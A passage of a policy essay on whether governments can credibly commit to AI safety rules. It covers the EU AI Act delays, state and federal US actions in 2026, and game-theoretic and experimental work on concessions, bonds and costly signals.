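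The Commission had wanted the rules to start once technical standards were available, with a final deadline in case the standards never came. Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan. But the law had fixed the old date too, and companies that now expect another extension have more reason to put off preparing.

The Omnibus tightened some rules as well as delaying others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Parliament had asked for a ban on "nudifier" systems, which produce fake nude images. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models also began in August 2026, as planned, so frontier developers were right to prepare for them. A company that had prepared a hiring tool for the same month was more than a year early.

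The EU relaxed the duties because too much of the preparation for them was missing. This is nearly the opposite of the problem Kydland and Prescott describe, in which the EU would have relaxed them because companies had already made their systems safe. California's repeated delays of its zero-emission vehicle rules are a closer comparison. No evidence has emerged that European companies deliberately avoided preparing in order to get the rules relaxed, as companies do in Gersbach and Glazer's model, and much of the problem was that the standards they needed did not exist.

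### Were the delays justified?

The best argument for delay is that standards are missing. The AI Act requires risk management, for instance, but a company needs technical detail to know whether its risk management system will satisfy a regulator. Without that detail, careful companies may build the wrong thing and have to pay again when the standard appears, so an early start would penalize the companies that tried hardest to comply. Parliament justified delay on these grounds, saying that guidance and standards should be ready first.

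The argument from cost depends more on who has to comply. It was strong in Colorado because the law reached small businesses and school districts, which cannot spread the cost of an impact assessment over millions of customers. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry also warned that companies would avoid the state. Such warnings are hard to assess, since the companies that make them benefit if legislators believe them. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' statement *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, James Coleman, the Senate president and a sponsor of the replacement, argued that the replacement still protected consumers and was "reasonable for businesses to comply with".

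Opponents reply that delays leave people unprotected and reward lobbying. Civil society groups accused the EU of weakening a global benchmark under pressure from large technology companies and Washington. The Mondaq overview attributes the EU's delay partly to unfinished groundwork and partly to politicians' desire for lighter rules. EPIC objects that the Colorado law exempts many industries likely to use automated decisions and does not let people sue under it when a company violates their rights.

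Delaying an AI rule does less harm where older laws cover part of the problem. A March 2026 article on Mondaq notes that a lender whose software disadvantages applicants from certain neighbourhoods can break American discrimination law whether or not a state has an AI law. It advises companies not to abandon their preparations just because the federal government is attacking state AI rules. Work done to prepare for an AI fairness rule therefore keeps some value even if the rule is dropped, because it also helps companies comply with discrimination law. No comparable body of older law covers a model that helps someone build a weapon, so developers who prepare for a frontier rule get less value from that work if a government drops it.

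The most relevant objection is about timing. The EU announced a start date for the duties, when it could have said in 2024 that they would start only once standards were ready. Then it would have broken no promise, and companies would have known that preparing early was a gamble. As it was, companies that trusted the date spent money that those waiting for the standards saved.

### New York's frontier law

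New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers large frontier developers, before the act's duties began. A March 2026 article on Mondaq still listed 19 March as the start date, but the final version starts on 1 January 2027. According to the article, the act is a "sister law" to California's, focused on the largest developers and the gravest dangers, and industry resistance influenced the outcome.

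Companies had little time to spend money on meeting New York's original requirements, so it is far-fetched to say that the state loosened them because of that spending. Lobbying and the wish for rules similar to California's are more plausible reasons. A similar law is also easier for developers to trust in one respect, because the work they do to comply with California's rules keeps its value if New York changes its law.

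The argument from cost is weaker for frontier rules than for Colorado's law. Frontier rules apply to a handful of very large companies that already run safety tests, and legislators do not have to worry about the effect on school districts. That may be one reason the EU delayed its high-risk duties but went ahead with enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. However, a handful of companies can organise their lobbying much more easily than thousands of employers and banks can.

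### Sudden restrictions in 2026

By the spring of 2026, American officials had become worried about frontier models, partly because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had refused to release publicly over safety fears. The White House drafted an executive order that would give the government access to the most powerful models for up to 90 days before their release, which surprised American developers who had expected light rules under Trump. Companies pressed for 14 days instead. The draft stated that it did not create a licensing system.

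Trump was due to sign the order on a Thursday in May but dropped it that morning. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had reportedly phoned to warn him that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Sacks had begun to object only the night before, fearing that a later government could make the voluntary reviews compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also called Trump to persuade him to drop the order. Musk and Meta said those conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

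What followed reversed the policy within weeks:

1. On 2 June Trump signed a different order. It asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for a 30-day review.
2. On 12 June the White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns about them with the Treasury Secretary.
3. In the last full week of June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 partners that the government had approved.
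4. On 26 June it partly withdrew the controls, so that Anthropic could share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. Fable 5 remained blocked, and the government did not say why.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian research group, concluded that vetting under the June order was "not voluntary at all" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). He suspected that the administration had made bringing down Anthropic a priority. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who was about to join OpenAI, thought the government's concerns were entirely legitimate but its response was probably excessive.

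Anthropic had already paid to train the two models and had begun its security effort in April, but this did not protect it from the restrictions. They were a severe kind of tightening, because there was no published test from which Anthropic could learn what it would have to do to sell Fable 5. But there is little sign that officials waited until the company had spent its money. They seem to have reacted to a security warning, and hostility to Anthropic may have been a second motive.

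Sudden tightening can make developers less willing to prepare even for a rule they expect to survive. Take the earlier example with a required belief of 67 percent, and suppose the developer now sees a one-in-five chance that, under the rule, officials will block its model after it has passed the test. A block would cut its income from $1 billion to $500 million. Its expected income under the rule therefore falls from $1 billion to $900 million, and the required belief rises to 80 percent. So a government that overrides its own procedure to look tough may get less safety work.

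Industry executives told Politico that the improvised restrictions were more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and a trade association began to push for formal rules. Some companies were afraid to press the White House too hard in case it retaliated with further export controls. Companies had also made a sunk investment, in a sense, by donating in the hope of being left alone, and Trump's promise to them lasted less than 18 months.

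Saif Khan, a former official in Biden's Commerce Department, attributed the sudden restrictions to the earlier loosening. He argued that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks, and so had hired no experts and prepared no procedure in case it later became alarmed. Khan served in the government whose policy Trump reversed, so he may be inclined to see this connection. But his argument is plausible, because the abandoned reporting rule would have given officials regular information about what developers were doing, and perhaps less reason to improvise.

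### Washington against the states

Even if a state keeps its commitment to its AI rules, Congress can override them. In 2025, a large budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, and directed the Commerce Department to identify those laws. When the first deadline passed in March 2026, the task force existed but had not sued anyone, and the Commerce Department had not produced its list. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection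 law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's.

None of this had the force of a statute, and EPIC argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency can erase state law. But pressure can work without a court victory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill on frontier models cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) covers the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, who later unseated a sitting state senator.

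In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the override. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It would stop states from adding duties on these developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are among the main things a state frontier law would require.

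Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that conflicting state definitions and requirements burden small businesses most. A national rule might also be more stable than fifty state ones, since a company would be relying on only one promise. The association claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of this is tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster use of AI.

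Fiefia replied on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states handle issues like fraud and children's safety. The worst outcome for developers may be a long period in which Congress threatens to override state rules but never does, because they could not rely on the state rules and would have no federal rule to prepare for.

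### The November elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 made a federal override of strict state laws less likely. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to their 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more disclosure and auditing when developers use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

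AI was an important issue in the 2026 midterms. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. Callander argues that politicians can ignore voters who don't know or care about AI. Many voters evidently did care in 2026, but people who oppose a new data centre may not notice a weaker safety test, which is harder to see.

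Two political funding groups fought over AI rules. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic's chief executive, spent more than 63 million dollars on candidates who favoured stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least 54 million dollars, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. The Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina on whom Leading the Future spent the most in the general election lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

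Leading the Future had more success in June. It spent 8 million dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress despite 15 million in support from Public First. His defeat could discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, but it also brought in more money and effort from Leading the Future's opponents. Campaign money also doesn't reliably buy a politician's position. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

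The new Democratic majority still cannot easily pass a strict federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto the result. These obstacles would also make a federal law hard to repeal, but for now they mostly keep one from passing. States face fewer obstacles, and Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. That makes new state rules more likely and repeals like Colorado's less likely, at least until the next elections.

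Developers may therefore have more reason to prepare for state rules than a year earlier, but not much more reason to trust the federal government. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to examine how developers test their models before release, and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A developer that follows this advice might continue its safety work but promise less in public, which would make it harder for a government to tell how much companies have already invested.

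## Does a visible concession at the start restore credibility?

A government that wants developers to believe it will apply a future safety test may first give them a concession, such as money, gentler enforcement or protection from lawsuits. The concession can encourage safety work by compensating developers for the risk that the government will later loosen the rule, or by signaling that the government means what it says. If the government would forfeit something by breaking its word, the concession also acts as a bond, which gives the government a reason to keep the rule.

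Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) separates the same three effects of hostages, meaning anything valuable that people put at risk so that others will trust them. In one example, a company is about to pay for an employee's training. If he signs a contract to repay some of the cost should he leave early, the contract discourages him from leaving and compensates the company if he does. If he instead buys a house near the office, the company gets nothing if he leaves, but moving again would be expensive for him, and the purchase suggests that he does not expect a better offer elsewhere.

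### Paying developers for the risk

In the earlier example, the work cost $300 million, and the developer needed to believe that the rule had at least a 67 percent chance of lasting. Suppose the government now pays $200 million to each developer that does the work. The required chance falls to 33 percent, because the developer keeps the money whatever happens to the rule. But the payment doesn't change whether the government would later gain by loosening the rule.

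The payment must also depend on the work. If the government gives 2 to every developer, including those that do nothing, the payment adds no incentive to invest, and the required belief stays at 67 percent.

A government can also attach the payment to its own later decision.

| When the developer that did the work receives 2 | Required belief |
|---|---|
| Never | 67% |
| Whatever happens to the rule | 33% |
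| Only if the government keeps the rule | 50% |
| Only if the government loosens the rule | 50% |

The last two offers look equally good to the developer but give the government opposite incentives. In the earlier case of secure networks, loosening the test after developers had invested saved the public 1 billion dollars. Suppose twelve developers also qualify for 200 million dollars each. If the government owes this money only when it keeps the rule, loosening saves another 2.4 billion, so the total gain from loosening rises to 3.4 billion. If it owes the money only when it loosens the rule, loosening costs it a net 1.4 billion. Paying developers only if the rule lasts can therefore make the government less likely to keep it.

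The payment's effect also depends on whether latecomers can claim it. When a late start cost the developer 1, it had to be at least 80 percent sure the rule would last to start now instead of waiting. A payment of 2 that is open to anyone who eventually does the work lowers this threshold to 67 percent. If only developers that start now can claim the payment, the threshold falls to 40 percent. A government that extends its offer to latecomers weakens the reason to start early, and companies may learn to hold out for the next offer.

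### When a concession reveals something

For a concession to work as a signal, developers must learn something about the government from the fact that it made one. Call a government sincere if it will keep the rule and insincere if it plans to loosen it once developers have invested. In the case of secure networks, investment cut the public's total cost from 8 billion dollars to 5 billion under the strict test, or to 4 billion under the loose one. So the investment is worth 3 billion to a sincere government and 4 billion to an insincere one, which gets the same protection and then saves a further billion by loosening the test. (The sincere government forgoes that billion, perhaps because it wants developers to trust its next rule.)

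Suppose the only way to get developers to invest is to make a concession that costs the government 2.5 billion dollars. A sincere government will pay, because it gets 3 billion in return. An insincere government will pay too, because it gains even more. It would accept any price that the sincere government would. Raising the price does not help, since at 3.5 billion only the insincere government would pay. An unusually generous concession might therefore be a reason to trust the government less.

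The result changes if the insincere government is also impatient. Suppose it counts later benefits at only half their value, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election. The investment is then worth 2 billion dollars to it today, but still 3 billion to a patient, sincere government. Only the sincere government would gain from making a concession that costs between 2 and 3 billion, so developers could tell the two apart. Twelve payments of 200 million dollars come to 2.4 billion, which is in this range, so the same money could compensate developers and reassure them.

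But the concession separates sincere from insincere governments only if the government bears the cost at once. If it spreads the cost over later years, through tax breaks for example, the impatient government discounts the cost along with the benefit and will again pay up to 4 billion. The concession also works only if insincere governments are the impatient ones. That is plausible when officials loosen rules to please voters before an election, but less so when they do it after carefully weighing harm against delay, as in Kydland and Prescott's argument.

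Developers will rarely see a perfect separation, but they can still learn something. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the government is sincere. All sincere governments make the concession, and so does a share $q$ of insincere ones. After seeing the concession, the developer's belief that the government is sincere should be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5q}.$$

If a quarter of insincere governments imitate the sincere ones, belief that the government is sincere rises to 80 percent. If all of them do, it stays at 50 percent, and the concession provides no information. For the developer that needs 67 percent, the concession is enough as long as no more than half of the insincere governments imitate.

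Some concessions appeal more to insincere governments than to sincere ones. Officials who want looser rules anyway may be glad to promise gentle enforcement. Suppose that 90 percent of insincere governments would make such an offer, but only half of sincere ones would. A developer that sees the offer then reads it as a sign of weakness, and its belief that the government is sincere falls from 50 to about 36 percent. The concession might still succeed. If it is also worth 2 to a developer that does the work, the developer needs to be only 33 percent confident that the government is sincere, so it invests despite trusting the government less than before.

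Even a convincing concession is evidence only about the government that makes it. In the earlier example of combined risks, the next election and new research alone reduced the rule's chance of lasting to 63 percent. That is below the 67 percent needed to justify investing, so even a developer completely convinced of the present government's sincerity would invest only if the concession also paid it something.

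### Sinking costs and tying hands

A bond can work whether or not the government that made the promise is sincere. In the example, loosening the test is worth 1 billion dollars to the insincere government once developers have invested, so it keeps the test if it would lose more than that by loosening it. Developers therefore don't need to know whether the government is sincere. A bond also costs a government that keeps its word only the expense of setting it up, while a signal costing 2.4 billion leaves a sincere government with only 0.6 billion of the 3 billion benefit.

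Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, draws this distinction for disputes between countries. Leaders can make a threat or commitment believable by sinking costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by creating "audience costs", the political punishment voters at home will inflict on leaders who back down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes the two as signalling and commitment, which earlier writers had often confused.

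A concession that the government cannot get back is a sunk cost, while a bond ties the government's hands. Fearon's model does not show that sinking costs will work for a promise about AI rules. A costly signal works when an honest sender gains more from being believed than a bluffer does. This condition may hold for a country that is ready to fight, but it fails for a government that promises not to exploit developers, because a government that plans to exploit them gains the most from their trust.

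Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make this argument about a much larger promise. They consider a future in which other countries fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to threaten their survival. Those countries might attack first to prevent this, so the United States would want to show that it would not use such an advantage against them.

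Invented numbers can illustrate their model. A war would lower the United States' payoff by 2. An aggressive United States would gain 5 by exploiting its advantage, and a restrained one would gain nothing. Suppose the rival will attack unless the United States first makes a gesture that lowers its own payoff.

1. The restrained United States will pay up to 2 for the gesture, because that is what it saves by avoiding the war.
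2. The aggressive one will pay up to 7, because it avoids the war and later gains 5 as well.
3. So a gesture cheap enough for the restrained type never puts off the aggressive one, and the rival learns nothing from seeing it.

The result is different if the penalty applies only when the United States exploits its advantage. Any penalty of 5 or more makes exploitation pointless even for the aggressive type. Patell and Guest show that both types then accept the penalty and act with restraint. The rival still can't tell which type it is facing, but it has no reason to attack.

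They identify two problems that a government regulating AI would also face. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be small compared with what the government can later gain by breaking its promise. In the case of secure networks, suppose that new models become so useful that the delay from the strict test costs the public 5 billion dollars instead of 3 billion. Loosening the test then saves 3 billion instead of 1 billion, so a bond of 1.5 billion that seemed large enough at the start no longer deters the government from loosening it. The bond would need to grow with the value of the products that the test delays.

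The type shift problem is that the promiser may change, either because new people take office or because the same people start to want different things. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. If the rival would lose 2 from war and 10 from being dominated, it will attack when it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a restrained United States will turn aggressive. The calculation assumes that an aggressive government would exploit its advantage, so it applies where the penalty is too small to prevent this. Unlike a signal about the old government's intentions, a bond should still work after a change of government if the new government would lose more by breaking the promise than it could gain.

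One of Patell and Guest's more promising ideas is an escrow, in which a neutral third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the promise is kept. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They see three difficulties. If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, the promiser can wait until then before breaking the promise. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. And a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might take the assets back by force.

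These difficulties are milder for a safety test. A government that loosens one is still subject to its own courts, and developers can refuse to prepare for its next rule. The bond can also be smaller. In the example, it has to outweigh a gain of $1 billion, whereas Patell and Guest need one that outweighs world dominance. They think restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, since partial reassurance may then be enough.

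### How people respond to costly signals

These arguments assume that people draw the right conclusions from what they see. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested this with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Depending on the version, the threat had cost X nothing, a little (2 on a scale from 0 to 10) or a lot (10). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

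Quek divided the participants among four experiments, which differed in when X paid and whether the payment depended on its later behaviour. X could not recover a sunk cost, whatever it did next. It paid a tied-hands cost only if it failed to carry out its threat. It paid an instalment cost over time, whatever it did. It paid a reducible cost at the start and got it back if it carried out the threat. The table shows the average ratings.

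| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalments | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With the first three types, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost did. The ratings were slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance. Quek relates this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only the deposit that X could recover made the threat more believable at both the low and the high cost. A high sunk cost raised the rating by 0.85 points, more than a strict reading of Patell and Guest's argument would suggest for a promise. But Quek tested a threat, and theory allows sunk costs to make a threat more believable.

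The ratings also depended heavily on the wording. A threat that cost nothing scored 3.11 in one experiment and 4.45 in another, although the situation was the same. That difference is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Quek's participants were also ordinary adults reading about imaginary countries, and a developer's lawyers would study an offer more closely. In earlier games that Quek ran, players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but players who saw the signal were no more likely to give way than those who did not. Companies might therefore ignore a government's expensive concession even if it was perfectly informative in theory.

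### Hostages in the laboratory

Experiments on hostages are closer to the case of a promise. They use variants of a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour or exploit that trust. In the basic game, the second player gains more by exploiting it. The first player expects this and refuses to rely on the second, and both end up worse off than if the trust had been given and honoured. Developers and governments are in the same position when the government would gain by loosening the rule.

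Raub adds a first step in which the second player can post a hostage, which that player loses if they exploit the first player's trust. If the hostage is worth more to the second player than the gain from exploitation, the first player can safely trust them. Raub and Keren (1993) developed a model of this kind in *Hostages as a commitment device* and tested its predictions in several experiments. The results supported the prediction that players use the hostage to work out what each would do at the later steps. They also supported a role for maximin strategies, in which a player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

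A developer that thinks in this second way would care less about probabilities than about what it has left if the government breaks its promise. In the running example, it would have 1, compared with 5 if it had never invested. Compensation of 4 for a loosened rule would make up the difference, so the developer could invest without trusting the government.

Raub reviewed this and later experiments and found that compensation strongly affects trust in practice. That is a reason to pay a forfeited bond to the developers that relied on the promise. Paying it to another country's treasury or to a charity might deter the government just as well, but the developers would still bear their own losses if the deterrent failed.

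Raub's fuller model includes accidents, where the second player honours the trust but things go wrong anyway and that player loses the hostage. People will then post only hostages of limited value. A government might similarly refuse to post a very large bond if it feared losing the money after dropping a test for a good reason, such as finding that the test measured the wrong thing.

Bonds can also hinder trust. In an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan (2002), binding contracts made it harder for people to develop trust, because they attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract and not to the partner. If a government kept its safety test only because of a bond, developers might trust it no more when the bond expired than they did at the start.

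### After a broken promise

Governments often make concessions because developers have already seen a promise broken. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied how trust recovers after a broken promise. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game with what they believed was the same partner. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

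The partner was scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and 9 dollars in every later round. Every participant saw these decisions, even in rounds when they had kept their money, much as a developer that stays out of a safety programme can still see how the government treats those that joined.

Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received false promises that their partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants got a new promise ("I give you my word. I will always return $9 every round"), some got an apology, some got both and the rest got nothing. The table shows the estimated effect of the new promise alone on the share of participants who passed their money, in percentage points. The right-hand column combines two of the study's estimates.

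| Round | Effect of a new promise if the partner had not lied | Effect of a new promise if the partner had lied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | +7 | +10 |

When the partner had behaved badly but had not lied, the new promise worked very well at first. Its advantage then shrank as participants who had received no promise saw the partner behave well and began to trust too. After a lie, the same promise had hardly any effect in the round when it was most needed. An apology alone made little difference, even to participants whose partner had not lied.

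The lies did lasting damage. By the sixth round, the partner had returned 9 dollars three times in a row. Yet participants who had received false promises, and no message since, were 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money than those whose partner had been equally greedy without lying. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, even with a promise, an apology and consistently good behaviour. "Never" is rather strong for a seven-round game, since their long-term figures come from a model that extends the trend beyond the rounds they observed.

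For a government, this suggests that announcing a firm date and then dropping it does more harm than never announcing one, and that another firm announcement will not repair much of the damage. But companies may not regard every changed policy as a lie. If voters have replaced the government, or if the law said from the start that the date depended on technical standards, companies may see a delay as more like the behavior of the greedy partner who had promised nothing.

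All the messages in this experiment were free, so it did not test whether a costly concession would have worked better than a promise. An earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan (1999), cited by Schweitzer and colleagues, offers some evidence that it might have. Apologies and offers of penance helped to restore cooperation after one player had let the other down. Words alone can be weak even when nobody has lied before. In Charness and Dufwenberg's *Broken Promises* (2008), when players in a trust game could send only a bare, ready-made promise, they behaved much as they did when they could send no message. Messages they wrote themselves worked considerably better.

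### Europe's lenient first year

Governments have offered AI developers several concessions that can be judged the same way. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. The Commission said that during that year it would treat developers who signed its code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet fully implemented it.

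The leniency probably helped developers that were already working on compliance, because they could do the work in a sensible order and with less fear of a dispute. If it lowered the cost of the work from 3 to 2.5 in the example, the required belief would fall from 67 to 58 percent. But any developer that signed qualified, whether or not it had begun to spend. If the leniency was instead worth 0.5 to developers that signed and then put off the work, the required belief would rise to 75 percent, because delay would be more attractive.

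The Commission's promise to be patient was a weak signal. The Commission could not have fined anyone during that year, so it gave up very little, and an authority that never intended to enforce the rules could have made the same promise. The promise was not a bond either, because the Commission had staked nothing that it would lose by extending the leniency for another year.

A sceptical developer could have read the offer as an admission that the Commission was not ready. Better evidence of the Commission's credibility came a year later, when the enforcement powers began on the original date. A grace period with a fixed end gives a government an early and fairly easy chance to keep its word. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, that kind of behaviour slowly restored trust. The EU weakened the effect by postponing the duties for high-risk systems at almost the same time.

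### Protection from lawsuits in California

As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 included a different kind of concession. Developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage if private organisations approved by the state certified their AI models.

A developer would have had to earn this protection, so it could work as compensation. If it was worth 2 and would last whatever happened to the state's other AI rules, it would lower the required belief to 33 percent, as a payment of the same value would. But the developer would benefit only if somebody sued, possibly years later. By then the legislature might have narrowed the defence, perhaps after a serious accident had made it unpopular. The developer would be relying on a second promise to make up for its doubts about the first, a problem that a cash payment avoids.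 A clause in a bill is also worth nothing until it is part of the signed law.

Legal protection can also reduce the safety it is supposed to encourage. In the example based on Tsoy's model, a firm chose 3 units of safety training to limit its accident losses. If the law shielded it from three-quarters of those losses, it would choose only 1.5 units. To leave the public as safe as before, the certifying organisation would have to require at least 3 units, and keep requiring them even when developers looked elsewhere for an easier certificate.

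The concession would reveal little about the state's intentions because the cost would fall mainly on future accident victims. Officials who planned to loosen the rules could grant it as readily as those who planned to keep them. It also would not deter California from weakening its safety duties later, since certified developers would keep their protection and the state would lose nothing. Some developers might reasonably conclude that the state was offering protection because it feared they would leave, and press for more.

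### A national standard in exchange for state laws

The third and largest offer, made in proposals before Congress, is to override some or all state AI laws and set a national standard for frontier developers. Companies would no longer have to follow rules that differ between states, and supporters hope this would make them more willing to accept a strict national rule.

The saving could be large for a developer that operates everywhere, but whether it encourages safety work depends on the order of events. If the override starts at once and the national standard comes later, developers benefit whether or not they prepare, so the required belief does not change. The ten-year ban on state rules that the Senate rejected in 2025 was an extreme example because it offered the benefit without any national standard. An override that applied only to developers already meeting the standard would give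 each developer a reason to start preparing.

If Congress overrode the state laws, a company that had prepared for New York's would also lose any advantage it expected over unprepared rivals, unless the national standard required the same work. Fabrizio found that power companies responded less to a state's policy if the state had earlier repealed a different one. Congress might likewise make its own promise less credible by cancelling the states' promises.

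An offer to override state laws would make developers less confident that Congress is sincere. Congress would lose little by making it, because it would be giving up the states' powers rather than its own. Members who want lighter rules would support an override anyway, while many who want strict rules would hesitate to give up state laws before seeing the national standard work. This resembles the case in which 90 percent of insincere governments and half of sincere ones make the offer, and the developer's belief that the government is sincere falls to about 36 percent. The outline that Representative Trahan published in November 2026 is harder to interpret as a sign of insincerity, because it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Members who want lighter rules would gain much less from it, but so would developers.

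Congress could turn the override into a bond by making it lapse if anyone weakened the national standard. Patell and Guest describe a similar mechanism in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Under such an AI law, loosening the national standard would bring back the state rules that the industry had worked to remove, so even developers that disliked the standard would have a reason to defend it. This would deter a regulator from enforcing the standard less strictly, if a court or some other outside body could decide when the standard had been weakened. It would do less to restrain a later Congress, which could repeal the clause and the standard in the same vote.

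## Which institutions make AI rules hard to loosen?

The institution that holds a rule in place partly determines how much a later government can undo. An institution can protect a rule by increasing the number of people who must agree to loosen it, or by making them lose something if they do. Neither helps much if officials can stop applying the rule without formally changing it.

| Device | Who must agree to loosen the rule | What loosening costs them | How they can evade it without repeal |
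|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Criticism, and some trust among companies that prepared | Ignore it or grant exceptions |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the president or governor | Time, votes and public attention | Cut the enforcement budget or bring no cases |
| Independent regulator | The regulator, or a legislature willing to change its powers | A public quarrel with the regulator | Appoint a lenient head or leave posts empty |
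| Court review | Officials, and judges if somebody sues | Delay, and the work of defending their reasons | Keep the rule but stop enforcing it |
| Licence or contract | The government and the company that holds it | Damages, or the price of the company's consent | Squeeze the company through taxes or other rules |
| Auditors and insurers | The legislature that requires them | A fight with the auditors and insurers | Let developers choose easygoing auditors or thin insurance cover |
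| Rules in several jurisdictions | Each government separately | The costs above, several times over | Agree informally to go easy on the same companies |

### Statutes and executive orders

An executive order lasts only as long as the president wants it to. Trump, for example, revoked Biden's 2023 AI order in January 2025. To change a federal statute, the House, the Senate and the president normally have to agree. If each has an even chance of wanting a looser rule and decides independently, all three will want it only one time in eight. The statute then has an 87.5 percent chance of lasting, compared with 50 percent for the order. A developer that needs to be 67 percent sure the rule will last would start work under the statute but not under the order. In practice the three do not decide independently, and when one party controls all of them, the statute's chance of lasting falls towards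 50 percent.

A prepared developer also needs an agency to enforce the statute. If unprepared rivals can release their models anyway, the developer gains no more from the rule than it would after a repeal. Suppose that, if the statute survives, there is a 30 percent chance that the agency lacks the staff to apply it. The chance that the rule both lasts and is enforced is 87.5 percent times 70 percent, or about 61 percent, and the developer no longer has enough reason to start preparing.

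California's SB 53, a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Weakening the law requires the approval of both chambers of the legislature and normally the governor's signature. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can reduce its duties under SB 53 without the legislature's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Zhu found that developers weakened their existing commitments much more often than they strengthened them.

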